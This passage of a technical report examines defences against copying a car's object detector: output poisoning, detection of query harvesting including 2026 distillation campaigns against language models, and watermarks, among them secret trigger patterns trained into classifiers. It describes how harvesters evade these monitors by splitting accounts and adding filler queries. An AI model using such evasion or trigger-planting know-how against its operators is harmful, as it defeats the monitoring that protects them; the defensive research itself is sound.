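Here y holds the true probabilities and ỹ the ones the operator sends, which must also add up to 1. Each row of G is the direction in which training moves the parameters if the answer is entirely one class. Gᵀy is the sum of these rows, weighted by the true probabilities, and gives the step the true answer would cause. Dividing it by its length leaves only its direction. The limit ε is the total change the operator allows, from 0 to 2.

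The operator can't see the harvester's copy, so it calculates G with a network of its own. An untrained network with random parameters worked best.

As a small example, take a copy with two parameters and a target that returns 70% van, 25% truck and 5% bus. Suppose the rows of G are (2, 0) for van, (−1, 1) for truck and (−1, −1) for bus. The true answer then causes the step

0.70 · (2, 0) + 0.25 · (−1, 1) + 0.05 · (−1, −1) = (1.10, 0.20)

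The operator compares this direction with those of the three extreme answers, each 100% certain of one class. "Van" differs by 10°, "truck" by 125° and "bus" by 145°, so the operator mixes some "bus" into the true answer. The limit determines how much:

| Limit ε | Share of "bus" mixed in | Answer sent (van, truck, bus) | Resulting step | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 20% | 56%, 20%, 24% | (0.68, −0.04) | 14° |
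| 0.95 | 50% | 35%, 12.5%, 52.5% | (0.05, −0.40) | 93° |

With the lower limit, users still see "van" as the most likely class, but the harvester does too. With the higher limit, the step points slightly away from the correct one, but honest users get "bus" instead of "van".

### What poisoning achieved, and how harvesters get around it

In tests with 50,000 queries, poisoning lowered the accuracy of a copied digit classifier from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the target lost less than 1 point. The accuracy of a copied bird classifier fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, while the target lost 2 points. Random noise lowered the target's accuracy far more for the same protection.

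The best countermeasure Orekondy and colleagues found for the harvester was to discard the probabilities and train only on the most likely class. This could restore all of the copy's original accuracy against the version of the defence that never changes that class. Against the version that sometimes changes it, the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier remained 9 points less accurate, but that version also gives some honest users wrong answers.

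Later work improved the method without removing this weakness. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) describes a method that changes the direction of training more than the original. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues, 2023) describes one that alters answers 37 times faster than earlier defences and needs no additional network. Khaled and colleagues also tested it on compressed models for small devices, so computing time is no longer the main obstacle.

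Attackers have improved too. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) copies classifiers from their labels alone, and it evaded prediction poisoning better than the other attacks in its comparison. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes attackers who submit several variations of an image and average the answers to remove the alteration. But Orekondy and colleagues found that querying cropped and mirrored versions did not defeat their defence.

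Mei, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (2025) that an alteration applied to everyone must stay mild and so gives minimal protection, especially against harvesters who use only the labels. Some operators may prefer to alter only the answers sent to suspected harvesters, but they first need a way to detect them. *Let Them Steal* (2026) still describes defences that alter outputs as difficult to use where quality matters.

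### Altering boxes and scores

Prediction poisoning doesn't transfer directly to a detector that returns one class and one score per box, because there are no other class probabilities to change. Li and colleagues suggest lowering the scores of some confident detections at random. A harvester who discards low-scoring boxes would then lose real objects. Li and colleagues did not test the idea and acknowledge that it could affect ordinary users.

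If the operator lowers the scores of 5% of correct detections below a customer's threshold, the customer misses that 5%. The harvester can restore some of those detections with MEAOD's label corrections, but a customer who needs an immediate answer may not be able to.

Moving or resizing the boxes is no better. Koda and Morikawa resized the boxes of a few percent of objects by 5% to 20%, as a mark to be recognised later. Copies made from the altered boxes had mAP within about 0.3 points of that of copies made from unaltered ones. Enlarging every box by the same factor would affect more labels, but a harvester could probably reverse it. *Smooth bounding box for object detection* (2026) estimates the average scaling error in a dataset and corrects it, either for all objects together or separately for each size range.

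Small alterations to a detector's outputs barely affect a copy, and large ones harm customers, so an operator gains more by withholding fields that customers don't use.

### Braking and steering need the true output

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* notes that protecting a model without making it worse is particularly hard in high-stakes applications. In a car, the functions that brake and steer need the unaltered object list without added delay, which would lengthen the stopping distance.

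An operator can therefore reduce or alter only a copy of the list, after the safety functions have received the original. Safety functions must never use the altered copy. Suppose a later software update adds a parking warning that takes object positions from the message for the display. If the operator has rounded those positions to the nearest metre, the warning could come half a metre too late.

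Altering the display can be dangerous. In a car that steers and brakes under the driver's supervision, the driver may look at the screen to check whether the car has detected a cyclist. If the display randomly hides detected cyclists, the driver may brake unnecessarily, or learn to ignore the screen and later overlook a real failure. Invented objects could also make the driver brake suddenly. Simplifying the display is safer if it follows fixed rules the driver can learn, such as leaving out everything more than 60 metres away.

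Messages to other vehicles must also be accurate, because those vehicles may brake in response. Online customers who use the answers for safety need accurate ones too, and an operator can't always tell which customers these are.

### Other people who need the outputs

Repairers have to calibrate the camera after replacing a windscreen, and need to see whether the system detects a test target in the right place. Encryption can also stop a replacement camera from working until someone installs a new key. An operator that lets only its own workshops see detections and install keys makes repairs more expensive and may face objections from independent garages.

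Hiding outputs denies safety researchers the data that lets them test cars without the maker's help. Wang and colleagues, for example, would have needed each manufacturer's permission if their rented cars had encrypted the CAN bus. Manufacturers could then refuse access to their critics.

Accident investigators need to know whether the detector missed a pedestrian or the planning software failed to react to a correct detection. They can't determine this from speed and braking data alone. The car should keep an unaltered record of the object list from the seconds before a crash, with the matching images and the time of each entry. Encryption can protect this record, provided that investigators can get the key without relying on the operator's cooperation. The driver may also need the record in court.

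### Choices for the invented car

These choices assume that the invented car has all the usual output channels:

| Channel | What the operator should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Braking and steering functions | Send the full, true list without added delay | Any loss of accuracy or time could cause a crash |
| Dashboard display | Show nearby objects with general icons, and round positions to the nearest metre; never hide objects at random or invent them | Drivers need to know what the car has noticed, but not the exact box or score |
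| CAN bus | Send only the lane position and the few objects that other control units need; authenticate these messages but leave them readable | They contain little that a rival can't measure cheaply, and repairers and researchers use them |
| Automotive Ethernet | Encrypt the object list with a separate key for each car | It carries every box at full precision, and few outsiders need all of them |
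| Messages to other vehicles | Send true positions and only the classes that the warning requires | Other cars may act on them, and they come without matching images |
| Supplier interface | Give engineers full outputs during development, and remove unused fields from the production version | Engineers can't test the system on altered data, but production cars reach far more people |
| Debug port | Require a certificate for one car that expires; offer repairers a separate calibration screen | Debug software may record images and labels already paired |
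| Crash record | Store true outputs and images, encrypted, with access for investigators | An altered record could hide the cause of a crash |
| Visible behaviour | Change nothing | The car has to brake in public, and this reveals very little about its detector |

The display needs the most compromise. Rounding positions to the nearest metre hardly changes what the driver sees, but judging by the position errors that Yoo and colleagues studied, it makes the positions poor training labels. The harvester can still take the class from the icon and get the box from a free detector. Using one icon for bicycles and motorcycles withholds a distinction that free models often get wrong, and the driver can tell them apart by looking at the road.

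## Detecting harvesting while it happens

An alteration to every customer's outputs has to stay mild, but an operator who knows which accounts are harvesting can be strict with those and leave the others alone. The operator can look for these accounts because an online interface can record which account sent each image and when. These records show how many images an account sends, how varied they are, how much they differ from the system's usual inputs, and whether several accounts seem to be connected.

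Volume is the easiest of these to measure, but on its own it is weak evidence of harvesting. MEAOD copied a road detector with 10,000 images. A customer who sends one image a second from a single camera would reach that number in under three hours, so a limit that stops MEAOD would also stop ordinary customers. A harvester can also stay under a limit by opening more accounts. With Google's free allowance of 1,000 images a month, ten accounts would be enough to send 10,000 images in a month.

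### PRADA and the distances between images

Many early attacks on classifiers began with a few real images and then sent thousands of altered versions, each a fixed step away from an earlier one. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a statistical test for this pattern. For each new image, the test measures the distance to the most similar image stored from the same account and class. The team expected the distances for an ordinary customer's images to form a bell curve, and the distances for altered images to cluster at a few values.

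After 100 queries, PRADA discards extreme distances and calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic W, which is close to 1 when the remaining distances fit a bell curve. It raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold. On a digit classifier, a threshold of 0.96 caught two attacks within 130 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms.

Detecting attacks was harder with traffic signs. A threshold of 0.87 produced no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. Raising it to 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries, but caused many false alarms on pictures that a car's camera might take while approaching a sign. These pictures resemble each other much as altered copies of a single picture do, which is a problem for any service whose customers send video.

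Without those sequences, the false-alarm rate at 0.94 was 0.1% per batch of 50 queries. A customer who sends 10,000 images sends 200 batches. If the batches are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%.

A harvester can evade PRADA by adding filler images that restore the bell curve. The team estimates that this takes at least 3 to 10 extra images for each useful one. Splitting the work among accounts takes fewer images, since 100 accounts could send 100 images each before PRADA checked any of them. *D-ADD* (2025) also finds PRADA unsuitable against attacks like Knockoff Nets, which send unaltered photographs from another collection.

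### Images that look out of place

An operator can also judge each image separately by checking the classifier's confidence in its answer, since low confidence may mean the image is unlike anything in the training data. Mei and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using a simulated harvester that sent CIFAR-100 images. They set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary queries passed. The confidence test then let through 34% of the harvester's queries, while PRADA let through 96%. When the ordinary customers' photographs came from a different collection, the confidence test let through 58%.

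Mei and colleagues' own method, ADD, examines a window of an account's most recent queries. For each class, it compares the average and spread of the queried images' internal features with those of the training images. ADD let through none of the harvester's queries in the first test and 1% in the second, with windows of only 8 and 16 queries.

ADD assumes that honest customers' images resemble the training data more than a harvester's do. This is doubtful for detectors, because a harvester who sends a road detector anything other than road scenes gets back mostly empty lists of detections. Li and colleagues adapted for two road detectors a method that judges images one at a time. Their published rates work out to it catching 7 of 16 harvesters and wrongly flagging 24 of 40 ordinary users, which is worse than guessing.

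### Measuring how much of the detector an account explores

OSD is a defence for detectors from the team behind MEAOD. It relies on a harvester needing examples of everything the detector can recognise, while most customers send similar scenes again and again.

OSD first maps the detector's training data. Li and colleagues keep the part of the detector that extracts visual features unchanged and add a small network, which they train to place similar objects close together and spread different ones evenly. They then go through the training data and keep an example as an "anchor" only if it differs enough from all the anchors chosen so far, which leaves about 20,000 anchors.

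When an account sends images, OSD cuts out the detected objects, places them on the map and marks every anchor that has a similar object nearby. The coverage is the share of anchors marked, and the account's score is

v = coverage / number of queries

Suppose a customer's camera watches one junction, and its 1,000 images cover 200 of the 20,000 anchors. Coverage is 1% and v is 0.00001. A harvester whose 1,000 images cover 3,000 anchors has a v of 0.00015, 15 times higher. OSD flags an account as suspicious if v exceeds a threshold. Since coverage can't exceed 100%, v eventually falls for every account as queries accumulate, so an operator should compare accounts at the same number of queries.

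OSD then tests its suspicion by randomly shifting the boxes of large objects in its answers to the account. A harvester who trains on these answers gets a substitute that is worse at finding large objects. If the harvester uses that substitute to choose the next images, those images should contain fewer large objects. OSD divides the share of large objects after the shifting by the share before it, and blocks the account if the ratio is low enough. A drop from 30% to 21%, for example, gives a ratio of 0.7.

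Li and colleagues tested OSD on detectors for road scenes, everyday scenes and aerial photographs, using four architectures for each. The harvesters used CloudLeak or MEAOD. For the road detectors, they drew their images from BDD100K, and the ordinary users' images came from KITTI and TuSimple, two other driving collections. Each detector faced 8 simulated harvesters and 20 simulated ordinary users. The paper reports accuracy and false-alarm rates, from which these counts follow:

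| Task | Coverage alone: harvesters caught | Coverage alone: ordinary users flagged | Both steps: harvesters caught | Both steps: ordinary users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road scenes | 31 of 32 | 11 of 80 | 28 of 32 | 4 of 80 |
| Everyday scenes | 31 of 32 | 13 of 80 | 28 of 32 | 4 of 80 |
| Aerial photographs | 31 of 32 | 10 of 80 | 26 of 32 | 2 of 80 |

On road scenes, the full method caught 88% of harvesters and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary users. It caught the harvesters early, when their copies had only about 12% of the target's mAP. The checks increased the road detectors' computing time by 10% to 18%.

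With 4 false alarms among 80 users, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 12%. All 80 users drew their images from the same two collections, whereas a real customer with vehicles in many countries would cover more of the map and look more like a harvester.

Harvesters who know about OSD can also adapt. When they added empty backgrounds or pictures of only common objects, OSD caught 20 of 32 on road scenes. The second step also works only if the harvester uses the substitute to choose images. If the harvester picks all the images in advance, the shifted boxes won't affect the choice, and OSD will clear the account. The harvester gives up little by doing this, since randomly chosen BDD100K images still gave MEAOD's copy 70% of the target's score, compared with 81% for the full attack.

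Honest customers whom the first step flags by mistake also get the shifted boxes, so an operator shouldn't shift boxes that customers may rely on for safety.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to harvesters. A test that catches 99% of harvesters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 99 harvesters and 9,999 honest customers. About one alarm in 100 would be correct, and reviewing every flagged account would take about 1,700 hours at 10 minutes each.

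The false-alarm rate matters much more here than the detection rate:

| Harvesters caught | Honest accounts flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (OSD on road scenes) | 5% | 88 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

Combining two tests helps if they make different mistakes. If a second test had the same 99% and 1% rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 98 harvesters and 100 honest customers would fail both. Two tests that examine image content will often flag the same unusual customers, so an operator gains more by combining a coverage test with a check of something like payment details.

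Many suppliers of perception systems have few customers, which makes false alarms easier to check. With 500 business customers, a 1% false-alarm rate means about 5 false alarms, and the supplier can phone each of those companies. A service open to the public should instead respond to a single alarm with a mild measure, such as a lower query limit or a request for identification, and block an account only after further evidence.

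### Looking for groups of accounts

Splitting a harvest among many accounts makes each account look ordinary, but the accounts may still resemble one another. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested whether an operator can find such groups from the queries alone. It used real chat messages, so the results apply only partly to images.

The method summarises the topics of each account's questions over a week and compares them with those of the previous four weeks. It then looks for groups of accounts whose topics have shifted in the same direction. Ordinary users also form such groups, for example when a class works on the same homework, so the method raises an alarm only if a group stands out more than ordinary groups did in past weeks.

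Khilar simulated a harvester with 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 questions a week. When the questions came from public datasets, the method detected the group in 86% to 100% of weeks, at a false-alarm rate of about 2%. When the harvester mixed in natural questions, a version of the method detected the group in 50% to 96% of weeks. Tests that examined accounts one at a time detected almost nothing.

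In these tests, the harvester controlled 14% to 50% of the accounts. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no usable way to detect harvesting, and the 100 harvesters in the example above make up only 0.01%. Honest benchmarking also set off the alarm about 80% of the time when a group ran a standard set of test questions from 3 or 10 accounts. A car maker that compares several suppliers' detectors on the same test images could look just as suspicious.

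An operator can find the rest of a group more easily once it knows some of the members. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) does this using only the times at which requests start and finish. Suppose eight programs share 40 accounts, and each program waits for an answer before sending its next request. At most eight accounts are then busy at once, and the number hardly varies, whereas it would vary much more among 40 unrelated customers.

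Starting from 20% of a group's accounts, this method ranked the others within 20 minutes. It ranked a member of the group above an unrelated account in 92% to 100% of comparisons, for several common ways of dividing requests among accounts. But a company that spreads legitimate work over several accounts produces the same pattern. A harvester can avoid the pattern by giving each program its own account, though this nearly halves throughput when account limits are tight.

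The timing signal may be weaker for an image service because requests from the same group would overlap less often. Chatbots often take seconds to finish an answer, while the detectors in Li and colleagues' tests took 0.1 to 0.35 seconds per image.

### The campaigns against language models in 2026

The best-documented large cases involve language models. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 accounts that breached its terms of service. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot's targets included computer vision.

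Anthropic linked the accounts through network addresses, payment methods, coordinated timing and other data attached to requests. One proxy network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed harvesting requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

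US security agencies made broader accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that those three companies, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It adds that the Chinese government was probably aware of this. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction.

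Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the advisory's warning signs, which include round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and accounts that act together. The agencies recommend stricter identity checks and sharing information between companies. They also suggest giving suspected harvesters subtly altered answers, or moving them to a weaker model, without telling them.

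Some of these measures suit an image service better than others:

| Sign or countermeasure | Use for an image service |
|---|---|
| Identity and payment checks | Works equally well, and makes it more expensive to open many accounts |
| Links through network addresses and payment details | Works equally well, since it doesn't depend on what customers send |
| Sharing addresses and account details with other operators | Useful if a harvester uses several services, but exposes honest customers' data |
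| New accounts that reach their limit at once | A weak sign, because a new customer may upload an archive |
| Use around the clock | Almost worthless, because many cameras run day and night |
| Repetitive prompts on valuable topics | Needs replacing with a measure of image content, such as coverage |
| Secretly altered or weaker answers | Unsafe if a customer may use the answers to steer, brake or warn people |

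SecureWorld notes that operators can easily mistake benchmarking or use by large business customers for harvesting, and that honest customers may now wonder whether they are secretly getting worse answers. Harvesters may notice the worse answers too, since the advisory says they run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

Detection can work well against very large campaigns. According to provider figures quoted in Khilar's paper on timing, classifiers ban tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If 24,000 of 1,000,000 accounts belonged to harvesters, a test with that rate would flag fewer than 1,000 honest accounts. Even if it caught only half of the harvesters' accounts, more than 90% of the accounts it flagged would belong to harvesters. A harvester who needs 10,000 road images can work on a far smaller scale, which makes detection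 harder.

### Why a recorder in a car leaves no trace

Almost none of these methods work when a car's owner films the screen or records the data bus. The camera captures ordinary roads and the detector sends its usual messages to the other control units, whether or not someone is recording. The operator receives no queries, so it has no unusual choice of images to notice. Even if the car sent its maker a full log of its detections, the log would show only normal driving.

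An operator can monitor for harvesting where the harvester has to request something from it. If the debug port requires a certificate, the operator can record who requested it, for which car and for how long. A workshop may need an hour to calibrate a camera, so a request for hundreds of hours of object lists would stand out. The operator can also monitor a supplier interface if customers fetch outputs through the operator's servers, but not if the software runs entirely on the customers' computers.

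The car itself could detect a harvester who feeds pictures directly into its computer. Juuti and colleagues suggest using PRADA on devices with a single user, where a harvester can't split queries among accounts. It needs only 1 to 30 megabytes of memory, but its false alarms on approaching traffic signs make it a poor choice for a car. A simpler check would compare the movement in the pictures with the wheel sensors' readings. If the scene moves past at 50 kilometres an hour while the wheels are still, someone is probably feeding in a recording, unless the car is on a train or ferry. The harvester could defeat this check by also feeding in matching wheel signals. A false alarm must never disable emergency braking, so the car should respond only by closing the debug port.

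### What fleet data could show, and what it would cost drivers

Many cars regularly send their maker data that might reveal a device plugged into the diagnostic port, long daily drives, or repeated trips past the same schools. The data would not reveal a second camera pointed at the screen, and it may not reveal a device that only reads signals from the wiring.

The visible signs also have innocent explanations. The 50 cars from the earlier example, each driven for two hours a day, look like commuters' cars. Taxis drive much further, and delivery vans repeat their routes. Some drivers use aftermarket kits that read the data bus, like those in Wang and colleagues' study. Suppose a maker has 1,000,000 cars on the road and 2% of them have some device plugged in. If the 50 harvesting cars are among these 20,000, only one in 400 of the cars with a device belongs to the harvester.

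To narrow the search, the operator would have to examine where and when people drive. Location histories show where drivers live and work, which doctors they visit and where they worship. The operator would be collecting this data from 999,950 cars that aren't harvesting, and thieves, employees or courts could later gain access to it. That is a serious privacy risk to take for such weak evidence.

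An operator can learn the most useful fact, how many hours a diagnostic device spends requesting object data, without tracking anyone. The car can count those hours and report the total only if it exceeds a limit far above what repairs require. The report needs no location or route, and the owner's manual can explain what it contains. This method would miss any recorder that captures data without requesting it.

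## Marking outputs so that a copy can be recognised

An operator can rarely detect a recorder that only reads a car's signals, but the operator can add a secret pattern, called a watermark, to those signals. It can then look for the pattern in a rival's data or in the outputs of a rival's model. US patent application 2023/0379188, *Vehicle Data Protection*, published in November 2023, describes how a car could do this.

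### What the patent application describes

The method has five steps:

1. A computer in the car selects the data to protect, such as detected objects, their predicted paths or steering commands.
2. It chooses a watermark to suit the way an outsider could get the data. A mark on the dashboard display, for example, has to be large enough to show up at the screen's resolution and refresh rate.
3. It adds the mark inside a secure control unit, before the data leaves through an open channel such as a data bus, a screen or a radio. The functions that brake and steer can receive unmarked data through a protected channel.
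4. The car sends a secret key to a database outside the car, together with any message hidden in the mark, such as the car's identification number.
5. To test a suspect model, the operator gives it a set of chosen inputs and uses the key to search its outputs for the mark. If the mark contains an identification number, the operator may learn which car the data came from.

The application suggests, for example, that the car could slightly shift the boxes around vehicles and pedestrians on a display, or change the timing of detections. It could also change how an error varies with the image. If the error in a vehicle's estimated orientation normally rises steadily with the image's brightness and contrast, the marked version would follow a curve instead. Finding the same curve in the errors of a rival's system would raise suspicion of copying.

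The car could add a small offset that varies over time to steering commands on an unencrypted bus, and the steering unit would remove or ignore it. The offset has to be harmless even if the removal fails and the car carries out the marked command. In messages to other vehicles, the car could hide the mark in the last digit of each number, which the receiver doesn't need.

*Vehicle Data Protection* says a mark could remain in a copy even after the copier retrains or adjusts the model, but it reports no experiments. Publication of the application doesn't show that the patent office granted the patent or that any car uses the method. The copy in one online patent database lists no owner or inventors. An operator who wants to build something similar should check the patent office's register first, because a granted patent could restrict their system.

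### Marks in copied data and marks that survive training

Some marks can identify copied data but leave no trace in a model trained on it. Training pulls a detector's boxes towards the average of the boxes it has seen on similar-looking objects. If the operator adds an offset d to each box, the copy's box for an image x ends up near

g(x) ≈ b(x) + E[ d | x ]

Here b(x) is the box without the mark, and E[d | x] is the average offset over all training images that look like x.

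If the operator shifts each box by 0.5 pixels to the left or right at random, with equal probability, the shifts for red cars average close to zero and the copy learns nothing of the mark. If the operator instead shifts the boxes of red cars to the right and all others to the left, the copy can learn the rule, because the colour is visible in the picture.

A random mark still identifies copies of the data itself. If the operator hides one random bit in the last digit of each box and keeps a list of the bits, an unrelated set of 40 boxes would match all 40 by chance about once in 1.1 trillion cases. But the operator needs to see the rival's training data, which is rarely possible outside a lawsuit.

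The application doesn't test how its examples would fare, but the averaging argument gives a fair idea:

| Mark | Can it identify copied data? | Can it survive training? |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted boxes | Yes, if the channel is precise enough to show the shift | Yes, if the shift depends on something in the picture |
| Errors that follow brightness and contrast | Yes, with enough examples | Probably, because the copy sees the same brightness |
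| Offsets in steering commands | Yes | Only if they depend on something the copy can observe |
| Last digits of numbers | Yes, until someone rounds them | No, because a detector's ordinary errors are far larger |

A mark has to be coarser on a display than on a data bus. On a screen where each pixel covers 20 centimetres of road, as in the earlier example, the smallest visible shift moves an object by 20 centimetres.

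Marks that identify a particular car are also hard to recover from a trained copy. If a harvester combines data from 50 cars, each with its own mark, each mark affects only a fiftieth of the data, and training averages it with the other 49. An operator may therefore want one mark that is different for each car or customer, to trace leaked data, and a second mark shared across the fleet, to recognise a trained copy.

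### How many boxes a test needs

A detector's boxes are never perfectly placed, so the operator has to find a small, consistent offset among much larger random errors. The test statistic is

z = m · √n / σ,  which gives  n = (z · σ / m)²

Here m is the average offset of the suspect's boxes in the direction the key predicts, σ is the typical random error of a single box, and n is the number of independent boxes. The result z is how many standard errors m is from zero.

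Suppose the operator shifts boxes by 0.5 pixels, the copy retains half of the shift, and each box has a random error of 4 pixels. Then m is 0.25, and the test needs (5 × 4 / 0.25)² = 6,400 boxes to give a result five standard errors from zero. If random error were the only possible cause of a false positive, a detector that was not a copy would produce such a result about once in 3.5 million tests.

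The number of boxes rises with the square of any loss in the mark:

| Shift added by the operator | Share of the shift that survives | Average shift in the copy | Boxes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | One half | 2.5 pixels | 64 |
| 0.5 pixels | One half | 0.25 pixels | 6,400 |
| 0.5 pixels, in a quarter of the training data | One eighth | 0.0625 pixels | 102,400 |
| 0.5 pixels | One tenth | 0.05 pixels | 160,000 |
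| 0.5 pixels, with a different mark for each of 50 cars | One hundredth | 0.005 pixels | 16,000,000 |

The boxes must also be independent, and boxes around the same car in consecutive frames are not. Suppose the operator collects its 6,400 boxes by filming about 213 cars for 30 frames each, and the errors on the same car have a correlation of 0.9. Each car then counts as about 1.1 independent boxes and the whole collection as about 236, so z drops from 5 to about 1.

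Measuring more boxes does not help if the suspect system has a bias of its own, because with enough data even an innocent difference in labelling, such as whether boxes include side mirrors, will be far more than five standard errors from zero. The operator should therefore compare marked objects with unmarked ones in the suspect system's outputs, so that a bias common to both cancels out.

### Bounding-box watermarking

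Koda and Morikawa of Fujitsu built a mark for object detectors that slightly enlarges or shrinks the boxes around one narrow group of similar-looking objects. A copy should learn to do the same, while an independently trained detector is unlikely to.

To choose the group, the operator cuts every object out of its training images and has a separate network turn each cut-out into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. A clustering program then groups objects with similar lists, starting with a very strict threshold for similarity and loosening it until the largest group contains the desired share of all objects, such as 2%. In a collection of everyday photographs, the 2% group appeared to consist of compact cars.

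When a customer sends an image, the detector finds the objects, and the service compares each object's appearance with the stored group. If an object belongs to the group, the service multiplies the width and height of its box by a fixed factor, such as 1.05, without moving its centre. All other boxes stay unchanged.

To test a suspect detector, the operator runs it and the original on the same images. It keeps the objects to which both assign the same class and boxes that overlap with an IoU above 0.7. For enlarged boxes, it then calculates

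S = (average of r over the chosen group) / (average of r over all other objects),  with r = (w_g · h_g) / (w_f · h_f)

The ratio r compares the area of the suspect's box, w_g · h_g, with the area of the original's unmarked box, w_f · h_f. A detector that draws all its boxes a little too large still gets an S of about 1. If a copy has fully learned a 5% enlargement in width and height, its boxes on the chosen group have about 1.05 × 1.05 ≈ 1.10 times the area, and S is about 1.10.

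#### How well the test recognised copies

For each setting, Koda and Morikawa trained 30 marked copies, and they compared these with 30 independent detectors that had learned from human labels. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen copy gets a higher S than a randomly chosen independent detector. A value of 100% means that the two groups did not overlap, and 50% is no better than guessing. The results for enlarged boxes, in percent, include some from the paper's first version in 2024, which tested pedestrians and riders, and some from the 2025 version, which replaced them with a subset of COCO:

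| Images | Size of the chosen group | Copies without a mark | Enlarged by 5% | Enlarged by 10% | Enlarged by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes, VOC | 1% | 31 | 43 | 52 | 67 |
| Everyday scenes, VOC | 2% | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Everyday scenes, COCO | 1% | 13 | 54 | 98 | 100 |
| Everyday scenes, COCO | 2% | 7 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Traffic lights and signs | 2% | 36 | 72 | 95 | 100 |
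| Traffic lights and signs | 3% | 38 | 91 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Pedestrians and riders | 3% | 52 | 73 | 79 | 84 |
| Pedestrians and riders | 5% | 87 | 96 | 99 | 99.9 |

The mark needed few altered boxes. The harvester's training data contained 110 in the VOC experiment at 2% and 26 in the traffic-sign experiment at 3%. The choice of group mattered as much as its size. At 1%, the VOC group consisted of coarse, barely recognisable objects, and the copies did not learn the mark reliably.

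The results were weakest for pedestrians and riders, where the copies seem to have learned only a small part of the mark. A 20% enlargement makes a fully marked box 1.44 times as large. The copies' boxes on the chosen group were typically 1.09 times as large as the original's, compared with 1.06 for copies without any mark. Less than a tenth of the enlargement survived, so the earlier calculation's assumption that half survives looks optimistic for some road scenes.

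The mark also survived some changes in the harvester's method. With boxes enlarged by 20%, the AUROC was 100% on everyday scenes and at least 93% on traffic signs when the copy used either of two other architectures. In another test, the target was trained on VOC and the harvester sent it COCO images. Enlarging boxes by 10% then gave an AUROC of 4% when 0.60% of the returned objects were altered, and 100% when 0.63% were. The difference in the number of altered boxes is too small to explain this jump, which probably came from the different groups that the program had chosen. These copies were poor in any case, with an mAP of 40 instead of 67.

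#### The cost to honest customers

The mark barely changed the accuracy of the copies, as the earlier section on altered outputs described. Koda and Morikawa don't report its effect on accuracy for honest customers, but one can calculate it for a single box. If a perfect box grows by 5% in each direction, its IoU with the true box is 1 / 1.10 = 0.91, and few customers would notice. At 20%, the IoU is 1 / 1.44 = 0.69, which counts as an error at the stricter threshold of 0.75. It is also just below the test's match threshold of 0.7, so an operator using such a strong mark should lower the match threshold, or the test will discard the objects on which the copy learned the mark best.

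#### Testing a car instead of an online service

Koda and Morikawa assume that the harvester offers the copy online, where the operator can send it any image. But a rival's car doesn't accept uploaded images, so the operator has to buy or rent one, read its outputs and run the original system on the same scenes. The operator therefore faces the same pairing problems as a harvester.

In the VOC experiment at 2%, the test used about 311 matched objects from the chosen group. If 2% of objects on the road belong to the group, the operator would need about 15,600 different objects to find 311 from it. At the 720 useful boxes an hour assumed for the invented car, this would take at least 22 hours of driving. A display that replaces boxes with standard icons may not show the mark, because it draws every compact car the same size.

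### Marks built into classifiers

Work on classifiers is older. In it, the operator usually trains the target to give a secret wrong answer to certain test pictures, called triggers, rather than altering answers to ordinary queries. For example, the operator might stamp a pattern on pictures of trucks and train the target to call them frogs. Later, it sends the same pictures to a suspect model and counts how often the answer is "frog".

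Early marks of this kind often disappeared during copying. A harvester's queries don't contain the triggers, and the target tends to process triggers with different neurons from ordinary pictures, so the target's answers to ordinary queries reveal little about the secret rule. In 2020, Jia and colleagues addressed this with entangled watermarks, adding a term to the training objective so that the target represents triggers and ordinary pictures similarly. A harvester who copies the ordinary behaviour should then also copy the mark. They reported that an operator could claim ownership with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries to a copy.

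Later methods simulate the copying in advance. *HoneypotNet* (2025) replaces a classifier's last layer with one that slightly alters the output probabilities. It tunes these alterations using a simulated copy, so that a real copy learns to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a picture contains a secret pattern. The operator can use the pattern to identify the copy or make it fail.

*T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a simulated copy, but adjusts the whole target model. The method begins with a target that already contains the mark and a simulated copy that does not. The simulated copy takes a small training step towards the target's answers on ordinary pictures. The method then measures how the simulated copy responds to the triggers and calculates how a change in the target would have altered that response. It adjusts the target so that the next copying step carries over more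 of the mark, while a second term keeps the target accurate on its normal task. The process repeats over three passes through the training images.

Mei and colleagues compared T2S with older marks on image classifiers. The simulated harvester sent 50,000 queries and received either full probabilities or bare labels. The table gives the share of triggers for which the copy returned the secret answer:

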